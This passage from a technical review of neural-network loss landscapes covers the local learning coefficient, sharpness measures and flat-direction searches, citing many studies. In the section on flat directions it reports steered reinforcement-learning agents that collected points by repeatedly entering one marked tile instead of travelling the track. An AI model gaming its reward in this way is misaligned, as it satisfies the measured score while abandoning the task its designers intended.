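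Lau and colleagues base theirs on how far the loss rises when parameters wander around the solution. Suppose they wander with a probability density proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is an adjustable factor called the inverse temperature. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the excess loss then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε), whose mean is λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at θ\*).

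Watanabe's theory recommends β = 1/log n. To keep the parameters near θ\*, Lau and colleagues add a pull of strength γ towards it. They generate the wandering by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps:

θ → θ − (s/2)[nβ∇L_B(θ) + γ(θ − θ\*)] + √s z.

Here s is the step size, L_B is the loss on a random batch, and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

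Mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, so estimates can be checked against them. Lau and colleagues did this for networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. For the largest networks, they used s = 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, and averaged only the last tenth of each run. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also compared the method with a slower one that uses full-batch gradients, and the two gave almost the same estimates on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

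The agreement has no full theoretical explanation. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees for such samplers hold only if the gradient does not grow too fast far from the solution. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for these guarantees to apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks and found that the most accurate one rescaled each parameter's steps much as Adam does.

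### How the estimate can mislead

If the step size s is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or infinite. If it is too small, the parameters have not finished spreading out when the run ends, and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues check for numerical error by calculating how often a standard correction would accept the sampler's steps, and they aim for 90 to 95 per cent. If the rate is lower, the steps should be smaller, although they wrote that the steps should be larger, apparently by mistake.

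The estimate can also be negative, because the sampler may find a region with a lower loss than the starting point. This is especially likely during training, when the parameters are usually not at a minimum. A larger γ keeps the sampler closer to the starting point, but it also makes the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the landscape.

In a direction of curvature h, a fully converged sampler contributes

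½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate instead of the theoretical ½. The contribution falls to half its proper value at h = γ/(nβ). Well below that curvature, it is proportional to h. The estimate then behaves like a weighted sum of curvatures, although the theoretical coefficient does not depend on the size of the curvature at all.

Short runs have a similar effect. In a nearly flat direction, noise gives the parameter a variance of only sT after T steps, however far it could spread in a longer run. With Lau and colleagues' settings for ResNet18, the halfway point for a quadratic direction is at a curvature of about 0.25. They found lower coefficients when they trained this network at higher learning rates, but part of that drop may reflect lower curvature instead of greater degeneracy, since higher learning rates also limit sharpness.

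Deep linear networks are probably an easy test here, because many of their directions are exactly flat. When the spectrum has no gap, the estimate depends on a cutoff, as a count of flat directions does. Sampler settings also vary widely between studies. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 steps with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. With these settings, the halfway curvature is about 0.0003 if the chains converge. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between related models instead of interpreting absolute values. Such comparisons require the same sampler settings, and even then a difference in curvature can look like a difference in degeneracy.

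### Developmental stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at points where the estimate briefly levelled off and then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure. For the language model, they found these changes:

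| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns to predict each token from the one before it. |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions. |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, start to focus on the previous token. |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. |
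| after 17,000 | They found no significant change. |

In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries. The researchers set the boundaries from the estimate alone, so they did not choose them to fit known events. But they had many possible behaviours to measure, and some were likely to change in any long stretch of training. The experiments also show only that the changes coincided, although the paper's title says that degeneracy "drives" development. Hoogland and colleagues call for work to establish a causal link.

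The language-model estimates also depended strongly on γ, the strength of the sampler's pull towards the starting point. With nβ of about 22 and the reported γ of 100, directions with curvature below about 4.6 contributed less than half their theoretical value, so the curve may partly track the steeper directions.

The estimate fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in the regression model between steps 40,000 and 320,000. While it fell in the regression model, many weights in the final normalization layer shrank to zero, which made the model's outputs insensitive to many other parameters. In the usual free-energy switch, the loss falls and λ rises. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain why training moved that way.

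### Degeneracy at a finite tolerance

Like a count of zero eigenvalues, the exact coefficient can jump when the loss barely changes. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example c²w² + w⁴, whose coefficient is ½ for any non-zero c, however small, and ¼ for c = 0. They propose measuring the slope of log V against log ε at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking ε to zero. With c = 0.1, this slope is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.36 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.50 at ε = 10⁻⁶, because the quadratic term only matters at small tolerances. How to choose the tolerance is still an open question.

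They also replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. The trained network is always a minimum of this loss, even if training stopped early. Another network can score zero only by giving the same outputs, not by making different errors of the same average size.

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) combine the behavioural loss with a finite tolerance. They take the difference between the trained parameters and a reference point, keep only its components along the k leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian, and find the smallest k that restores a chosen level of performance. They call this k the behavioral recovery rank.

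In one experiment, student networks of different widths learned to imitate a teacher network. Each added neuron brought 21 parameters but raised the rank by about 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, and by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. Three methods that prune individual weights or neurons did not detect this redundancy, since the number of parameters they kept continued to grow. The redundancy therefore seems to lie in combinations of parameters spread across many neurons. On MNIST digits, however, the rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so extra width does not always add mainly redundancy.

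The recovery rank still uses Hessian eigenvectors, so it does not distinguish a quartic direction from a completely flat one. It also depends on the parametrization, because rescaling ReLU units changes the leading eigenvectors. When k is small, the reconstructed network can be so far from the trained one that the behavioural Hessian no longer describes the loss there.

### Classifying dead directions

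In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proposes a way to distinguish quartic directions from flatter ones without sampling. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect a model's predictions. If the excess loss at a distance t along a degenerate direction grows as t^(2k), where k is the order, the Fisher value in that direction grows as t^(2(k−1)). Its slope on a log-log plot is therefore 2(k−1), which gives k, and the direction's own coefficient is 1/(2k). For example, if the output is t² and the target is 0, the squared error grows as t⁴ and the squared derivative of the output is 4t². The slope is 2, so k = 2 and the coefficient is ¼.

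*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) applies this to a single saved network by moving its parameters along a suspected dead direction. If the Fisher value stays at its floor, the direction is a symmetry and contributes nothing. If it rises with a definite slope, the loss eventually changes along that direction. In a transformer block with GELU activation, the predicted order for a hidden unit with no incoming or outgoing weight was 2, and the measured order was 1.95. A scan along a single parameter axis gave a misleading 1.26. The dead directions in a fine-tuned vision transformer were symmetries, whereas a vision transformer trained from scratch contained a genuinely dead unit.

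Finding the direction is a separate step that requires a method suited to each type of layer. The slope alone can be misleading where the path of a symmetry bends, so the size of the Fisher value also matters. Even correct orders do not determine λ by themselves. For example, the loss x²y² grows as t⁴ along the diagonal, which suggests λ = ¼, but λ at the origin is ½. Shirodkar notes that combining directions requires knowing how the sets of solutions meet.

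### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The main objection to applying these results to neural networks is that the theorems describe a posterior, while training follows one path through parameter space. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent need not find the parameters most probable under the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also notes that the theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient descent usually searches for a minimum on a fixed sample.

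In Chen and colleagues' toy model, gradient descent stayed at the pentagon even where the posterior gave more weight to the hexagon. The posterior assigns weight to regions whether or not a training run can reach them, and training can also slow down or stop near degenerate points. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker connection, in which the switches that do occur in training have counterparts in the posterior. Most of the switches they observed plausibly had one, but the analysis was inconclusive for two.

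*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) tries to relate training more closely to Bayesian inference by modeling long training runs as diffusion through a porous material. It argues that, under reasonable training settings, stochastic gradient descent settles locally into a posterior modified to account for which regions are accessible. This may describe the late stage of a run within one region, but the need to correct for accessibility shows that the ordinary posterior is not enough.

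Another reply is to use Bayesian theory only as a measuring tool. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a local Bayesian model and uses samples from it to study the network at that point. This does not require gradient descent to behave like a Bayesian sampler, but it means that a low λ only describes the neighbourhood of a solution and does not explain why training reached it.

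A separate criticism concerns the idea that a low coefficient means a simple solution. As Lau and colleagues recount, Skalse argued in 2023 that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ is circular. They agree that λ measures how precisely a particular model must set its parameters, not how simple the resulting function is. Their example has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

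w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ a complicated lookup table. If f₁ is the target, the squared error near w = 1 grows quadratically and λ is ½. If f₂ is the target, the error near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. This model therefore needs less precision to represent the complicated function. Lau and colleagues suspect that in real neural networks a low λ does tend to go with simpler functions, but they present this as a question for future work.

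## What curvature says about a network's behaviour

The fifth classical premise is that the curvature at a solution indicates how the network will behave on new inputs. In its strictest form, it requires that networks with the same behaviour have the same curvature, and that moving along a flat direction doesn't change behaviour. Models with two weights violate both requirements. A weaker version is that flatter solutions tend to perform better. Whether this holds depends on the data, the architecture and the measure of flatness.

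### One function, many curvatures

The loss ½(xy − 1)² arises when we train a network that multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, on the single input 1 with target 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. Their sharpness values, x² + y², are 2 and 100.01, so at a learning rate of 0.5 only the first is stable.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) extended this argument to ReLU networks, using the networks' rescaling symmetry. If we multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α at a minimum with Hessian H, the Hessian becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. Shrinking a layer that has some curvature therefore raises sharpness without limit. In a deep network, rescaling can also push many eigenvalues above any chosen value at once, so counting sharp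 directions does not avoid the problem.

Two other definitions of flatness also fail. One is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays within ε of the minimum. That region extends without end along the rescaling curve, so its volume is infinite at every minimum where both layers have non-zero weights. The other is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance. Rescaling can shrink one layer until the network is within that distance of a network where that layer is zero and the output is constant. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction when the search for the largest rise covers only a random subspace.

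But rescaling cannot make the sharpness arbitrarily small. If the target is c, the minima satisfy xy = c and have a sharpness of at least 2|c|. If L weights multiply to 1, the sharpness is the sum of their inverse squares, which is at least L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves a lower bound for deep linear networks that also grows with depth. The learning rate can therefore exclude whole functions as well as particular weights. In the two-weight model, gradient descent can settle at a fit with slope c only if |c| is below 1/η, apart from the borderline case. Stability thus limits how steep the learned function can be, which gives the fifth premise some support.

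### Sharpness measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Near a minimum, the worst-case version for small perturbations depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight model with target 1, all four entries are 1 at every minimum, so the eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any weight-by-weight rescaling that preserves the network's outputs.

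*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) instead treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as a single point. It defines quotient flatness as the trace of the loss's Hessian on the resulting space. In the two-weight model, this space has one coordinate, p = xy, but the loss's curvature still depends on how we measure distance. With a positive target c, the curvature at the minimum is 1 if we measure distance in p and c² if we measure it in log p.

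A third approach, used in the guarantees on test error known as PAC-Bayes bounds, combines sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that the combined measure is more robust, because rescalings that lower one quantity often raise the other. In the two-weight model, however, rescaling raises or lowers both together, because the sharpness and the squared length of the weight vector both equal x² + y².

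A measure that is unaffected by rescaling cannot determine where ordinary gradient descent is stable, and neither can the local learning coefficient. Miyagawa's stability results therefore apply to gradient descent on the quotient space.

### From flatness to smoothness

The two networks compute the same function, so their test losses must be equal. The usual argument for flat minima implies different losses because it relies on the test loss being a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of δ in a direction of curvature h raises the loss at the trained weights by ½hδ². For δ = 0.1, the increase is 0.01 at the flatter solution and 0.5 at the sharper one. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing justifies assuming such a shift.

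They develop an earlier argument by Chao Ma and Lexing Ying that links curvature to sensitivity to the input. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, so changes to the input and changes to W have related effects on the output. At a perfect fit with squared error, the average squared sensitivity to the input on the training data is at most

‖W‖² / (smallest squared input length) × trace of the Hessian.

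In the two-weight model with x as the first layer, the true value of the bounded quantity is 1 at every minimum. The bound is 2 at (1, 1) and 10,001 at (10, 0.1), so low curvature guarantees a smooth function only if the first-layer weights are also moderate. A study of 181 pretrained vision transformers found that sharpness correlated with its measures of sensitivity, and concluded that sharpness primarily measures how strongly a network compresses its inputs.

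Miyagawa proves a similar bound using quotient flatness and shows that mean-square stability with batch size B and learning rate η keeps quotient flatness at or below 2B/η. In a two-layer network with ten hidden units, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied this limit. Inferring low test error from smoothness requires test inputs to lie close to training inputs.

### Flat directions that change behaviour

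Moving the weights along an exactly flat direction of the loss can change the network's output on inputs outside the training data. For example, the linear model w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, trained on the single input (1, 0) with target 1, has loss ½(w₁ − 1)². The loss doesn't depend on w₂, but the model's output for the input (0, 1) is w₂. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 1000) therefore have the same loss, Hessian and local learning coefficient, but their outputs for this input are 0 and 1,000.

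The flat direction of xyu comes from a symmetry, so moving along it doesn't change the output on any input. This direction is flat because w₂ doesn't affect the output on any training input. The training loss has zero curvature along both.

Huang and colleagues searched for different networks along the flat directions around a trained one, using a method called Hessian null space continuation. They first replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the moving network's outputs with the original's on a fixed set of probe inputs. The method then

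1. finds the directions of lowest curvature using Hessian-vector products,
2. takes a small step within the space they span,
3. takes a few gradient steps on the new loss to restore the original outputs, and
4. recomputes the Hessian if the loss is still above a chosen tolerance.

The third step is needed because flat paths usually bend, as the curve xy = 1 does, so moving in a straight line changes the outputs slightly.

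The steps can be random or steered towards a goal, such as making the network's internal activity as different as possible. To steer them, Huang and colleagues divide the component of the goal's gradient along each eigenvector by 1 + λ/μ, where λ is the curvature in that direction and μ is the threshold for flatness. With μ = 0.001, a component with curvature 0.00001 shrinks by about 1 per cent, and one with curvature 1 shrinks about a thousandfold.

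The researchers first applied the method to five recurrent networks with 64 units that remember three binary values. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as fixed points of their internal activity, arranged like the corners of a cube. After a random walk, the fixed points were gone, and the activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the output. All the networks still solved the task with over 99.9 per cent accuracy, but some of the steered ones were less robust when the researchers disturbed their activity or made them remember for longer.

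The second test used a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and 512 probe images. Steering changed the weights by only 1.3 per cent in total length, but afterwards the network's internal representations resembled the original's less than those of seven other trained models, or even an untrained transformer, did. Accuracy on ImageNet, which the search did not use, fell by less than one percentage point. The pairs of images that the new network represented as most similar still shared content and colour, but their spatial layouts were hardly more alike than those of random pairs. The search directly minimized one of the similarity measures, so a low value on that measure was expected, but a second measure that it did not target also fell.

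For agents that learn from rewards, Huang and colleagues preserved the estimated total reward rather than the outputs, and steered towards different actions. One simulated fly had learned to find the source of an odour by surging upwind. The steered version followed the edge of the plume instead, and did better than the original when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction.

In another task, agents were meant to travel clockwise around a track but could collect points by repeatedly entering one marked tile. All ten original agents followed the track. After a search changed the agents' actions while preserving their points, the three whose actions had changed most stepped on and off one tile and made no progress around the track.

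These results show that very different networks can lie close together along nearly flat directions. The most unusual networks came from steered searches, so the results do not show how often training would reach such networks. In the memory task, random walks led to networks about as different from the original as independently trained ones are. The method also preserves outputs only approximately and only on the probe inputs, so behaviour on other inputs needs separate testing.

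### Sharpness and test error in large networks

Large classifiers provide a direct test of whether flatter solutions perform better. Most are trained with cross-entropy, a loss whose curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Adaptive sharpness does not remove this effect. Suppose a classifier with one weight w assigns probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) to the correct class. The curvature of its loss is 0.105 at w = 2 and 0.000045 at w = 10, although the classifier makes the same decision at both. Adaptive sharpness multiplies these curvatures by w², but the results still differ, at 0.42 and 0.0045.

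Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness with and without normalizing the outputs. They compared 56 vision transformers of the same architecture, trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. For each model, they searched for the weight perturbation that raised the loss most on groups of 256 training images. They then calculated the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower one.

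The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without normalization. Across wider experiments that included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it tracked test error. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike the training set.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, reply that such measures overlook many symmetries of transformers. An attention head compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices, so it has the same large family of symmetries as a two-layer linear network. Adaptive sharpness accounts only for rescaling individual weights, so *Hide & Seek* proposes a definition that accounts for the full set of symmetries. The overlooked symmetries could weaken a real correlation in transformers, but they are less likely to explain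 similar results in convolutional networks, which have no attention heads.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, report such results for ResNet and VGG image classifiers and for vision transformers. They trained networks from the same random initializations with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that computes each gradient after a small step uphill. Rescaling whole layers does not change two of their three sharpness measures.

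The regularized networks were often sharper than the unregularized ones, but they had better test accuracy, more reliable confidence estimates and greater robustness to corrupted images. Cross-entropy may explain part of the difference in sharpness, because an unregularized network can become very confident on its training data and therefore look flat.

Flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance among unregularized networks, but not among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one training recipe therefore need not hold across recipes. In a simpler experiment, moving two classes closer together made the solution sharper even though the network still classified every test point correctly.

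### When the flattest solutions generalize

Even among the flattest solutions, generalization depends on small details of the architecture. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct label is the product of the first two numbers. They defined the flattest solutions as the perfect fits with the lowest Hessian trace and trained the networks with SAM on one example at a time.

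| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes, with enough data | yes |
| Biases in the first layer | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes, for suitably complete training sets | yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

A short calculation shows why biases matter. With half the squared error as the loss, one example contributes

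‖h‖² + (d + 1)‖a‖²

to the average that makes up the trace, where h contains the outputs of the active hidden units and a their outgoing weights. The network's output a·h must be 1 or −1, so this contribution is at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30. A network reaches the minimum if exactly one suitably scaled unit is active for each example.

Two very different networks can have the lowest possible trace. One has four units, each detecting one combination of the first two numbers, and it is correct on every input. The other has a separate unit for each training example and outputs zero on everything else, so it fails on every unseen input. Without a bias, the boundary between a unit's active and inactive inputs must pass through the origin, which makes it much harder to isolate single examples in a large training set.

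With layer normalization, SAM found solutions that generalize, although other equally flat solutions do not. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the ones that generalize, but Wen and colleagues do not determine what it was.

Flatness is related to generalization in some of the cases studied in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026). In this two-layer model, each hidden unit sees a separate part of the input, and a student network learns from examples labelled by a teacher with the same structure. The researchers derived the test error and the Hessian spectrum for very large networks and checked them against gradient descent in networks with 2,000 trainable weights. They varied the number of training examples to test whether flatness increased as test error fell.

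When the student predicted numerical outputs, the average eigenvalue and the upper edge of the spectrum fell along with test error. The lower edge did so only when parameters outnumbered examples. In classification, the relation held reliably only when parameters far outnumbered examples, and it could reverse when there were fewer parameters than examples. Because changing the amount of data also changes the loss landscape, the analysis shows that flatness and test error can improve together as data are added, but not that choosing the flatter of two solutions for the same data would reduce test error.

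### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability

A single sharpness value also does not show which training examples produce the curvature. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full batches and squared error. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the class boundary, artificially exaggerated outliers, and mislabelled typical images.

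Each run was split into two copies when its sharpness first reached 2/η. One copy continued at the edge of stability. The other continued with half the learning rate, which kept it away from the edge until its sharpness rose to the new threshold of 4/η. When the copies were compared at equal values of learning rate times steps, the one at the edge had made more progress on the outliers and mislabelled images and less on the typical and boundary ones.

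Self-stabilization may explain this, because the drift that lowers sharpness also lowers a group's loss if that group's gradient points in a suitable direction. As an approximate test, Kwag and colleagues measured the gradient's alignment with the top Hessian eigenvector. When they displaced the outliers by the same distance in random directions, the alignment fell sharply and the outliers' advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the outliers' gradients shrank as the network's predictions for them became confident, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

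The effect also appeared in other architectures, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. How it affects test performance is less certain. In a cat-and-dog task, training at the edge made the network more resistant to adversarial changes in boundary images when those images dominated the sharpest direction, and less resistant when outliers did. Each comparison used a single random seed. If the pattern holds, two runs with the same sharpness could differ in robustness because different examples dominate their top eigenvectors.

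### Low curvature at high loss

Low curvature can also be a sign that training has failed. The loss 1 − e^(−x²/2) has its minimum at x = 0, where the curvature is 1. At x = 5, the loss is almost 1, but the slope and the curvature are both smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, so gradient descent barely moves.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, found something similar in physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. On difficult equations, some networks got stuck where the Hessian eigenvalues were small but the training loss was high. The researchers call this deceptive flatness and attribute it to gradients that carry little information.

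They also observed the opposite case, deceptive sharpness. In runs with five random seeds on an easier equation, which describes transport at constant speed, the largest eigenvalue rose steeply just as the loss fell fastest. The trained physics-informed networks they examined had eigenvalues above 1,000 and no peak near zero, unlike the ResNet-18 image classifier they used for comparison. A spectrum that suggests an image classifier is well trained can therefore mean something else in a network with a different kind of loss.

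### Steering between algorithms with equal loss

Local geometry might predict behaviour better if we compare known solutions and measure how the training data affect each one. *Patterning* tests this on transformers that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. One algorithm checks the nesting, while another checks only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match. The two algorithms agree on every training string, so both can reach perfect accuracy. Strings such as "))((" show which one a network has learned, because the counting algorithm wrongly accepts them.

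The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the local learning coefficient of each solution. The Bayesian posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient when losses are equal, so they used these estimates to design two types of additional training example, neither of which directly distinguishes the algorithms. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

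| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the revealing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | favour counting | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and with the "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned to count. But the coefficients changed as planned only for the "almost nested" strings, which raised the nesting solution's coefficient and barely changed the counting solution's. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the counting solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's by more.

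The experiment shows that this kind of measurement can identify training examples that influence which algorithm a network learns. It does not show that the coefficient determines the algorithm, because the added examples also change the gradients throughout training.
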